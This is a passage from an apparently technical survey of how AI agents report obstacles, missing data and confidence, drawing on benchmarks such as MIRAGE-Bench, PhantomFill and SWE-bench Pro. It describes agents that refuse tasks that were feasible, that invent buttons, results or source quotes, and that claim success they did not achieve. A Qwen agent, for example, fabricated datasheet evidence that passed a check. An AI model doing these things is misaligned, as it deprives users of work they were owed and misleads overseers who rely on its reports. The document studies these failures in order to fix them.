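In *WindowsWorld*, the threshold is 12/169, or 7.1%. An agent that declared failure on every task would score 6.6%, which is more than GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Qwen3-VL-Plus achieved with any form of input when run without an agent framework. In Kumar and colleagues' set, the threshold is 27/334, or 8.1%, and their agent succeeds far too often to gain from this strategy. For an agent near the threshold, though, a high score on infeasible tasks may mean only that it often gives up.

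A false refusal has different consequences for a user than for a benchmark score. It leaves the user with a task that the agent could have done, and may persuade them that no program can do it. They might then give up on a refund they were owed. A user who reads "I could not find the return option" is more likely to look for it than one who reads "This shop does not accept returns".

### Doing something else instead of reporting

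Agents that don't report an obstacle often invent a way past it. To study this in *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran agents in several test environments and looked for steps at which the agent already had enough evidence that the goal was unreachable. For example, a user might have asked the agent to fill in a field that the form clearly lacked. The researchers saved everything the agent had seen up to each of these steps, gave it to different models and asked each model for its next action.

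A judge model then put each response into one of three categories. In a faithful response, the agent recognises the obstacle and reports it. In a hallucinated one, the agent relies on something that isn't there, such as by clicking a button it assumes must exist. In an incomplete one, the agent does neither and typically keeps searching without making progress.

For each model, Zhang and colleagues publish the share of hallucinated responses and an average score. The other two shares can be calculated from these figures if the three categories score 1, 0 and ½ respectively, which fits the published averages.

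| Model | Reported the obstacle | Did neither | Acted on something invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 16% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 41% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 33% | 65% |

An agent that seldom invents does not necessarily report obstacles often. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also reported the obstacle less often, because it did neither in nearly half of the cases. Continuing to search can be sensible in ordinary use when the agent has looked in only one place, but the researchers had chosen steps at which there was already enough evidence to report the obstacle.

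*MIRAGE-Bench* has a separate set of cases with ambiguous, incomplete or misleading instructions, the closest it comes to contradictory ones. All 13 models hallucinated less often on these cases than on unreachable goals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rates were 20% and 46%, respectively. One possible reason is that a flawed instruction gives the agent something specific to question, whereas when a button is missing, the agent can guess.

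These rates don't show how often current agents invent things in everyday work. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers deliberately chose situations that provoke hallucination. Their judge agreed with human annotators on about 76% of a sample covering all types of case. The results for unreachable goals also don't measure false refusals, so a model that called every task impossible would have looked perfect.

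Tool-calling agents make a similar substitution when they answer from memory. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a model carried on without the necessary tools. In 91 of them, it gave a final answer without calling any required tool, although the prompt prohibited this. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public test sets, and they describe these cases as correct completions. But they report identical counts for correct completions and for runs that failed to stop, so it is unclear how many answers were right. Even if the memorised answers were right, memory can't replace a tool when the user needs current information, such as a bank balance.

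On a desktop, an agent can also alter the environment until the task appears possible. In the prompt for their gate, Kumar and colleagues warn against creating files, downloading unrequested extensions, and linking files to satisfy invented requirements. Suppose a user asks an agent to email last month's invoice, and the folder is empty. If the agent writes a plausible invoice and sends it, the recipient receives made-up figures. The user's sent mail will also appear to confirm that the task was done, so the substitution is harder to discover than an ordinary failure.

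Some substitutions are useful. If a photo editor can't export to the format the user wants, a separate converter may serve just as well. The agent should explain that the editor lacks the feature, then offer the converter, and wait for an answer if the change would be hard to undo. If the user has already allowed alternatives, the agent can go ahead, but its report should state the change: "The editor cannot export to this format, so I exported a PNG and converted it with another program." Reporting only "done" would hide that the agent had completed a different task.

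## Output formats that leave no room for a missing answer

An agent may also invent a result because its output format has no way to mark one as missing. Agents sometimes report to another program instead of a person. For instance, a shop's customer-service software might send an agent to a courier's website to look up a parcel, and require the delivery status in a fixed format so the software can update its records. If the courier's page doesn't load, the agent can report the failure only if the format has an option for it.

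The experiments on this problem use text and documents, not screens. They show how the language models behind computer-use agents fill in forms, but not how often the agents misreport for this reason.

### Schemas and constrained decoding

Structured output is text in a format that a program can read reliably. A common format is JSON, which stores data as named fields with values, such as `"delivery_status": "delivered"`. A schema describes the fields a program expects, including the type of value each one holds and whether it must appear (a required field). It can allow any text in a field or only values from a fixed list.

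A developer can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or enforce it with constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Constrained decoding permits only the tokens that fit the schema. It sets the other probabilities to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the rule as

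$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]}{\sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)}$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the model's unrestricted probability for token $v$ at step $t$, $V_t$ is the set of tokens the schema allows, and $q_t(v)$ is the probability after the restriction. The paper adds that a schema can influence the values even when the syntax is valid, because the model writes each field's name before its value and the name's wording can affect what follows.

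Suppose a courier's page fails to load and the model has to write a delivery status, which for simplicity is a single token. The model gives 90% to "unknown", 6% to "in transit", 3% to "delivered" and 1% to "returned". If the schema allows only the last three, their probabilities become 60%, 30% and 10%. The most likely output is then "in transit", and the finished record doesn't show that the model had given 90% to "unknown".

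An escape value is a permitted entry that marks the answer as missing or unknown. If a model gives "unknown" a 90% probability, a schema that allows "unknown" preserves that probability. But constrained decoding doesn't change the ranking of the permitted tokens, so an escape value helps little if the model gives it a low probability.

Developers have to add a value for missing answers themselves. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide requires them to mark every field as required, but they can allow a field to be null (empty). The guide also warns that the model always tries to follow the schema, so it can invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that a safety refusal takes precedence over the schema. That exception doesn't help when a page fails to load, because the model has no safety reason to refuse.

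Some prompts tell a model to enter a default value when it can't extract the real one. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, does this for required fields. The default is usually "#" for free text, and the first value on the list for a closed list with no stated default. A reader can recognise "#" as filler, but if a list of delivery statuses starts with "delivered", the default looks the same as a real result.

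### Valid output and true output

Structured output must be parseable, fit the schema, and contain true values, and each of these is a separate test.

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) studied the first two with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models that had the schema only in their prompts. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed validation. Most often, in 681 attempts, the model wrapped its JSON in formatting marks that the program couldn't parse. Removing the marks made only 48.0% of these outputs valid, because the others also broke the schema, mostly with text that was too long.

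A faithful value can also break the schema. Asked for an identifier for something named after a street address, one model wrote "888_7th_avenue". This matched the name, but the schema required the identifier to start with a letter. Validation catches this kind of error but not a false value that fits the schema.

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each field of the reply with a reference answer. The texts were encyclopedia passages and transcripts of meetings and scanned documents. For each kind of text, the table shows the model with the most accurate values.

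| Source | Most accurate model | Replies that fit the schema | Values exactly right | Replies right in every field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Scanned documents | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 0.9% or less |

The gap is clearest for GPT-5.4. On the passages, 99.9% of its replies fitted the schema, but only 82.5% of its values were exactly right. In an example from a meeting, a model gave a product's target age as "25 to 35", while the reference answer was "15 to 35 years". A program could not detect this mistake from the format or the number.

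Strict scoring accounts for part of the gap. "United States" is marked wrong if the reference answer is "American", and correct items are marked wrong if they are in the wrong order. With partial credit for matching words, GPT-5.4's score on the passages rises to 88.7%. Singh and colleagues work for a company with a model in the ranking, though it doesn't come first on any of the three sources. Because the source texts contain the answers, the benchmark measures extraction mistakes, not what a model does when the answer is missing.

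Constrained decoding mainly improves the format. Singh and colleagues tried it on the meetings with three models. The share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies that fitted the schema rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, but the model's value accuracy rose only from 23.7% to 27.0%. GPT-5.4 got slightly worse on both measures. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that call software tools. Enforcing a schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but its share of correct calls by only 5.5. It did not change the accuracy of two other models that already produced valid calls.

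*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that constrained decoding made every output from five small models fit the schema, but didn't fix cases where a model left out a call that the instruction required. A rigid schema can also interfere with reasoning. According to *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a small model may need to write out intermediate steps, and a schema designed for software may leave no suitable place for them.

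### The same question in prose and in a schema

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when the input doesn't contain the answer to a question. It showed them forty social-media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting. Any specific description of the reaction was therefore invented.

Each model got the same question in three formats:

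- **Prose.** The model answered in two to four sentences and could simply say that it had no replies to read.
- **A schema with an escape value.** The model could enter "insufficient_evidence" in closed lists and null in other fields.
- **A schema without one.** The model had to choose a sentiment from a closed list, list a minimum number of themes and give a representative reaction.

Usman tested thirteen models, including nine open models that he ran on his own hardware. Each figure below comes from 40 trials, except the Opus figures, which come from 53 trials for each schema.

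| Model | Invented an answer in prose | With an escape value | Without an escape value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Six other open models | 82% to 100% | 100% | 100% |

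GPT-5.5's results are the best evidence that an output format can cause a model to invent an answer. It invented an answer in one of 40 prose replies, in none of the structured replies when the schema included an escape value, and in all of them when it didn't. The schema was only a request in the prompt, so GPT-5.5 could have ignored it and explained the problem in prose. A language model graded the prose replies and a program checked the structured ones, but this is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

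The other models provide weaker evidence. Most open models invented an answer in over 80% of their prose replies, so a schema without an escape value could not raise the rate much. Six of the nine open models ignored the escape value when they had one, and two more nearly always did, though Usman writes that all nine ignored it. The ninth, Gemma 4 26B, invented fewer answers with the escape value than in prose, but still did so 60% of the time.

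Adding an escape value to the schema greatly reduced invented answers only for GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B. It increased them for Haiku, which refused to fill in the schema without an escape value. When the schema had one, Haiku filled it in and invented an answer in 58% of trials.

Usman also tested an instruction that prohibited the models from inferring sentiment and told them to say when they had no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, it had cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%. With the schema that had no escape value, it made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5. It stopped Phi-4 from inventing answers, and Phi-4 instead entered null in every field, although the schema didn't offer that option. Opus rarely invented anything with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, so even a result of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate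 as low as about 72%.

### When the decoder enforces the schema

A model that has the schema only in its prompt can still reply in prose. To remove that option, Usman ran five of the open models with constrained decoding. Without an escape value, they invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials. With one, they did so in every trial.

The models occasionally used the escape value, but only where it made little difference. In 200 trials, they used it 12 times for how controversial the post was and never for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. In a typical case, the model called the reaction positive, listed three themes, quoted a reply that nobody had written, and then reported insufficient evidence about the controversy.

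Usman interprets this as a choice to avoid the escape value wherever using it would mean giving no answer. A simpler explanation is that these models have learned to write a specific sentiment after a field name such as "sentiment", and constrained decoding preserves that tendency. The same five models had invented answers in 82% to 100% of their prose replies. The test shows that an escape value alone doesn't prevent invented answers, but not that constrained decoding caused them. Usman did not run this test on GPT-5.5, the model whose behaviour changed most between formats.

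### Closed lists, free text and broken formats

A second set of inputs shows which fields lead the model to invent answers. Usman wrote twenty customer-support tickets that listed details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but stated that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. As before, GPT-5.5 invented nothing when it answered in prose or when the format included an escape value, but it invented something in every trial when the format had no escape value.

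| Field | What it accepted | Inventions by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | One value from a closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | A list of entries | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Any text | 0 of 20 |

For the quote, GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available". The sentiment field didn't allow such a note, so the model chose a value such as "frustrated", apparently based on the ticket's high priority and three earlier contacts. These results contradict the claim in Usman's abstract that GPT-5.5 quoted customers it never heard.

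The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of a closed list, because the fields also require different kinds of answers. Guessing someone's mood from a ticket takes less invention than making up their words. Free text isn't a complete safeguard, since the open models used it to invent reactions to the posts. Still, if a closed list has no option for a missing answer, even a model that recognises the gap can't report it there.

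The Claude models often broke the format instead. Without an escape value, Haiku answered in prose in all 40 trials on the posts, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. On the tickets, Haiku and Sonnet refused in every trial, although Sonnet had invented reactions to 90% of the posts. Opus returned valid JSON with its own two fields, a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When Usman supplied the transcript of the call, all four frontier models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't refusing all such forms.

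A reply that breaks the format is honest, but the receiving program may treat it as a crash or request another. In Verma's set-up, the software returned the validation error to the model and requested a new reply up to three times. Retrying is sensible after a formatting mistake, but after an honest refusal it means requesting the same unavailable answer again. Opus's structured refusal is easier to handle because the program can at least read the reason, even if the program has to be changed to accept the refusal.

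*PhantomFill* is a preprint by one independent researcher, who constructed its English input texts. It covers only posts and tickets, and none of its tasks involve a graphical interface. Sonnet behaved differently on the two, which also suggests that the rates won't carry over to delivery pages. The experiment is stronger support for testing a form with missing information before relying on it than for any particular estimate of how often agents will invent an answer.

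### A schema that blocked the agent's tools

A format can also prevent an agent from looking for the answer at all. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes an agent in a service being developed at the chip maker Infineon. The agent used software tools to open datasheets, find values such as a sensor's operating range, and return them with the source text. In one configuration, a Qwen model passed the accuracy check on every item without opening any datasheets.

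The failure happened in these steps:

1. The developers attached a JSON schema to each request so that the final answer would have the right format.
2. With Anthropic's models, the schema applied only to the final reply, so the agent could use its tools first.
3. The software that served the Qwen model instead enforced the schema from the first token of every reply.
4. A tool call starts with a token that didn't fit the answer schema, so the model could not call a tool.
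5. The model filled in the answer anyway and invented the source text that was supposed to support it.

The values were right, probably because the model had learned them from public datasheets, so a check that compared only the values with the datasheet counted the runs as successes. Ye and Lin found the problem because the log of tool calls was empty. They fixed it by removing the schema from the requests and adding a tool for submitting the answer. The model could then call the other tools first, and it read the datasheets.

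This fault came from one combination of software and is not an unavoidable result of structured output. Anthropic documents using tool calls and a structured final answer in the same request. But a browser agent could fail in the same way if its clicks are tool calls and the harness enforces the report's schema too early. For example, it would return a parcel's delivery status without visiting the courier's site. The model couldn't have memorised that status, as it might have memorised a sensor's operating range, so the answer would be a guess.

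### An order status after the page fails to load

Suppose a browser agent has to look up order 4417, but the tracking page shows only an error. The harness expects this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string"},
    "delivery_status": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["processing", "in_transit", "delivered", "returned"]
    },
    "expected_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
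  },
  "required": ["order_id", "delivery_status", "expected_date"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "enum" limits the status to four values. The agent must give one of them and a date, and it can't add another field to explain that the page failed. Only the order number field accepts free text. A note there would fit the schema, but the program would then look for an order called "page failed to load". If the decoder enforces the schema, the agent will probably return something like "in_transit" with a plausible date.

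A better schema reports the result of the lookup separately from the status of the parcel:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string"},
    "page_opened": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "text_seen": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "lookup_result": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["found", "not_found", "page_unavailable", "not_checked"]
    },
    "delivery_status": {
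      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "enum": ["processing", "in_transit", "delivered", "returned", null]
    },
    "expected_date": {"type": ["string", "null"], "format": "date"}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "page_opened", "text_seen",
               "lookup_result", "delivery_status", "expected_date"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The agent can now return a truthful report that fits:

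```json
{
  "order_id": "4417",
  "page_opened": "Tracking page for order 4417",
  "text_seen": "This page is temporarily unavailable",
  "lookup_result": "page_unavailable",
  "delivery_status": null,
  "expected_date": null
}
```

Using null alone would hide why the status is missing, and the right next step depends on the reason.

| Lookup result | When the agent should use it | Evidence to include | Next step for the program |
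|---|---|---|---|
| found | The page shows a status for this order | The words that give the status | Update the record |
| not_found | The page loaded but shows no status for this order | What the page showed instead | Check the order number |
| page_unavailable | The agent tried to open the page and couldn't | The error message, if there was one | Try again later |
| not_checked | The agent never tried to open the page | None, or a note on what stopped it | Run the lookup |

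Health records provide a precedent for such reason codes. *CodeSystem data-absent-reason*, part of the organisation HL7's FHIR standard for exchanging medical data, includes "not-asked", for a value that the workflow never led anyone to obtain, and "asked-unknown", for a source that was asked but did not know. A Danish list based on the same codes, sundhed.dk's *ValueSet ehealth-data-absent-reason* (2023), includes "error", for information missing because of a system or workflow fault. These three codes correspond fairly closely to "not_checked", "not_found" and "page_unavailable", respectively.

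HL7 also warns that using "masked", its code for information withheld for privacy or security, may itself breach confidentiality. An agent that tells a user a hidden record exists might likewise reveal something the user has no right to know.

The evidence fields come before the result because OpenAI's system writes fields in the order the schema lists them. The model will therefore have already written the error message when it chooses the lookup result. This may make "page_unavailable" more likely than if the model chose a result first and then had to support it, but a developer should test that with the model they use.

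The schema still allows contradictions, such as "page_unavailable" together with "delivered". A simple rule in the harness can reject these. The developer could also define separate formats for found and missing results, though OpenAI allows such alternatives only inside an object, not at the top level of the schema.

### What the better schema leaves unsolved

The agent may still invent a status even when the schema lets it report a failed page. Suppose it looks up 100 orders and the page fails to load for ten of them. With the original schema, it has to invent ten statuses, so at most 90% of the reported statuses are true. With the better schema, an agent that always reports the failed pages gives 90 statuses, all of which can be true. But an agent that used the escape value in only 10% of cases, as Sonnet did on the posts, would still invent nine statuses, and only 90 of 99 (91%) would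 be true, which is almost no improvement over the original schema.

The agent can also invent the evidence, as the Qwen model did with the datasheets. The harness can check the quoted text against a saved copy of the page, but genuine text may come from the wrong page. In a later test, Ye and Lin gave agents either empty documents or a datasheet for a different component. Only 8 of 100 runs produced an answer. All eight answers were wrong, and six accurately reported what the wrong datasheet contained. A browser agent could similarly quote the status of another order.

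Even text from the right page can be out of date, and the agent can misread it. An agent may also report "page_unavailable" after one attempt when reloading would have worked. Usman's rule that every closed list needs an escape value doesn't address these cases, because the schema only limits what the agent can report and doesn't affect how thoroughly it checks.

The receiving program also has to preserve the distinction. If it replaces every null with "processing" because its database doesn't accept empty entries, the customer will see an invented status despite the agent's honest report. *ExtractBench* (2026), which scores data extracted from documents, counts a value as a hallucination if the correct entry is null, and a missing field as an omission if the source has a value. A developer who measures both can see whether a new escape value has reduced invented values or has merely led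 the model to leave out answers it could have found.

The order example is also easier than many tasks because looking up an order's status changes nothing. An agent that submits a return needs another value, such as "submitted_unconfirmed". WebArena-Verified's status codes also lack such a value.

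## Confidence stated as a probability

An agent's report format could also have a field for the probability that the task succeeded. Software could then use that number, along with how much harm a mistake would do, to choose between "done", "failed" and "could not verify". This works only if the numbers are informative. Researchers test this by recording the probability the agent states in each of many runs and comparing it with whether the run passed the outcome check.

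### Three measures

Suppose there are $n$ runs. Let $p_i$ be the probability stated for run $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed success rates. The researcher sorts the runs into bins by stated probability, such as 80% to 90%, and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of runs that succeeded:

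$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of runs in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is their success rate and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average stated probability. An ECE of 0.20 means the success rate and the average stated probability differ by 20 percentage points on average.

**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

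$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, one that always says 50% scores 0.25, and one that is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher number than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half:

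$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_i > p_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_i = p_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0)$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every success has a higher stated probability than every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order matters, so halving all the probabilities leaves AUROC unchanged.

### Two agents with the same success rate

In a hypothetical example, two agents each succeed on 60 of 100 runs. Agent A always reports a 60% chance of success, while Agent B reports 90% on every run that succeeds and 80% on every run that fails.

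| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.262 |
| Brier score after correction | 0.24 | 0 |

Agent A rates every run at 60%, and 60% of its runs succeed. It is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help the user decide which runs to check.

Agent B's stated probabilities are badly wrong. The runs it rates at 90% always succeed, a gap of 0.1, and the runs it rates at 80% always fail, a gap of 0.8. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.38$. This value depends on the choice of bins, a weakness of ECE that Lin and colleagues also point out. If one bin held both 80% and 90%, the errors in opposite directions would partly cancel and the ECE would be 0.26.

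The Brier score favours Agent A slightly. It can be split into three parts, which show why:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \tfrac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \tfrac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}_b - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{separation}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{base rate}}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the overall success rate, and the formula is exact when all runs in a bin have the same stated probability. The base-rate part is 0.24 for both agents. The other two parts are zero for Agent A. Agent B has a penalty of 0.262 for poor calibration and a credit of 0.24 for separating successes from failures.

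Agent B is far more useful once its scores are corrected. A developer who has outcome checks for these runs can replace "90%" with a number near 100% and "80%" with a number near 0%. This removes the calibration error while keeping the separation between successful and failed runs. No such correction can help Agent A, because every run would get the same new number in place of 60%.

The correction requires past runs that have known outcomes and resemble future runs. Even if 60 out of 60 runs succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 95%, so the developer shouldn't replace 90% with exactly 100%.

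### Coding agents before, during and after a run

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) applied these measures to coding agents. Three models attempted 100 tasks picked at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change about four files on average. The estimated chance of success came from a separate agent running on the same model as the working agent, not from the working agent's closing message. This second agent could read files but not run the code.

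Before a run, the estimating agent saw only the task and the original code. During the run, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished change. In a variant of the final review, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving a probability.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
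| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Some of these estimates are the success rate plus the published average overconfidence, so rounding may put them off by a point.

The estimates were also poor at distinguishing successes from failures. After the run, AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. Before the run, when the estimating agent had less information, it was 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the before and after scores could be due to chance, though the score was higher before the run for all three models.

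An agent that always stated its model's true success rate, as Agent A does, would have had Brier scores of about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, which are better than the 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36 scored by the reviews after the run.

Confidence estimates fell during the run, mostly regardless of whether the run succeeded. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. It fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 over the same period. A harness that stopped Claude whenever its confidence dropped would have ended successful runs as well as failing ones.

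Looking for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points and reduced the ECE for all three models. GPT's estimates fell almost as much on successes (11 points) as on failures (12 points), so the search didn't help separate the two. Kaddour and colleagues also applied a standard statistical correction to GPT's ordinary reviews, which gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But a correction of this kind normally leaves the ranking of the runs unchanged, and the AUROC of those reviews was only 0.58. The corrected estimates, like Agent A's, would therefore be accurate on average but of little help in judging any one run.

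For Gemini and Claude, the bug search lowered the estimates more on failures than on successes. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own. The search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

### Why reviewing finished work may not help

A review's findings, like a completion claim, are evidence of success only if they are more common in successful work than in failed work. Finding that a code change looks plausible may not be such evidence, because a capable model's code looks plausible even when it is wrong.

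Suppose a model succeeds 35% of the time, and its changes look plausible in 95% of successes and 90% of failures. By Bayes' rule, seeing a plausible change should raise the estimate only from 35% to about 36%. A reviewer that outputs 73% is treating plausibility as strong evidence of success.

In one task, the agent had to add support for a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the run, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success because the solution required an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After seeing the finished change, it found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who sees a proposed solution anchors on how reasonable it looks.

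The reviewer also runs on the same model as the agent that did the work, so it may repeat the original misunderstanding. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of changes, so favouring one's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence.

The bug search can help when it turns up evidence the reviewer would otherwise have missed. In another task, a one-line change that added an identifier to a list of fields also failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier, and gave it 25%.

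For a computer-use agent, the equivalent is to reopen the order page instead of rereading its own account of the run.

### Claims and confidence in a design task

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tests the effect of new evidence more directly and measures both completion claims and stated confidence on the same attempts. The agents built mechanical parts by writing computer-aided design (CAD) code, without operating a graphical interface. Four models attempted 13 tasks three times each under each condition, for a total of 156 attempts per condition. Geometry software then measured each part against the specification.

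Rodrigues and colleagues define a silent failure as an attempt in which the agent produced a valid part that can be displayed, explicitly claimed completion, and failed at least one check. This is narrower than a false success because it excludes completion claims with no valid part.

In one condition, the agent wrote the code once and reported without seeing measurements. In another, it received measurements and could revise the part. The harness then accepted a completion claim only after the agent had seen the measurements of its final version. In a third, a planner, a coder and a checker, all running on the same model, split the work.

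| | No measurements | Measurements before claiming | Planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful parts | 100 | 121 | 96 |
| Completion claims | 153 | 126 | 89 |
| True claims | 98 (64.1%) | 121 (96.0%) | 85 (95.5%) |
| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |
| ECE | 0.324 | 0.091 | 0.110 |

The silent-failure rate understates how often the agents without measurements were wrong, because it leaves out 33 of their 55 false claims, which came with no valid part. Their claims were also uninformative, since 64.1% of them were true, the same as the share of all their attempts that succeeded.

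Measurements alone did not fix this. When the agents got the same feedback but could claim completion on a version that nobody had measured, only 67.6% of their claims were true and there were 14 silent failures. The difference in silent failures could be due to chance, but the difference in claim precision is too large for that. Two of the four models ran this comparison three months after the main test, so it is less well controlled.

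With measurements, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.65 to 0.83 for DeepSeek V3.2, meaning their confidence better distinguished successes from failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no failures, so its AUROC could not be computed. Qwen3.7-Max stated a confidence near 100% regardless of the outcome, and its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.50. Its ECE still improved from 0.149 to 0.051 because its success rate rose from 85% to 95%, closer to its stated confidence.

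An agent can report low confidence and still falsely claim success. In one attempt, DeepSeek had to make a bushing, a hollow cylinder, with a hole 30 mm long. The measurements showed that the hole stopped at 15 mm, and the agent mentioned this in its last message. It still claimed completion, with 60% confidence.

The rates depend heavily on the tasks. One specification, for an L-shaped bracket, had two reasonable readings and accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures. Without it, silent failures fell from 11.1% to 1.4% when agents had to see measurements before claiming success, so the main result holds. But 13 tasks are too few to predict how often agents would fail silently in other design work, let alone on websites.

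### Confidence in a single click

The closest evidence on graphical interfaces covers single clicks rather than whole tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGUS, a benchmark separate from the OSWorld audit described earlier. In each test, a model receives a screenshot and an instruction and gives the position of one click. The click is correct if it lands inside the target's box.

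The methods try to predict which clicks will miss. Some ask the model how confident it is, some sample several clicks and measure how much they differ, and others use the model's internal state. The researchers tested 27 methods on four open models and four datasets. They could test only eight on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the providers don't expose those models' internals.

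On the open models, the most reliable methods read internal states or compared them with those from earlier examples. The best of these reached an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model and dataset. The best AUROC from asking the model was lower, between 0.52 and 0.72.

Results from asking the commercial models varied widely:

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence across datasets and ways of asking |
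|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 to 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 to 0.97 |

Gemini's 0.97 comes from an easy dataset on which it hit only 45% of the targets, while the open models hit about 88% or more. Its misses there may have been unusually easy to recognise, so the 0.97 is weak evidence that Gemini can judge its clicks in general.

A developer can't safely choose a method by testing it on a different model. Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods for each model and dataset, then measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged 0.705 among the open models, but only 0.08 between a large open model and the commercial ones.

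Methods based on internal states often ranked errors well but were still poorly calibrated in several cases, with an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.40 even after correction. Another test measured how large a circle around each click had to be to contain the centre of the target 90% of the time. On one of the harder datasets, the radius had to be between 833 and 1,547 pixels for the open models, which would cover much of a typical screen.

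Click-level confidence can still prevent some mistakes. *SafeGround* (2026) samples several possible clicks and measures how widely they scatter. If the scatter exceeds a threshold, the agent doesn't click. The threshold is set to limit the share of the agent's clicks that are wrong. A harness could use this method to stop an agent from clicking "Pay" when the click's location is uncertain, but it wouldn't show whether a payment succeeded.

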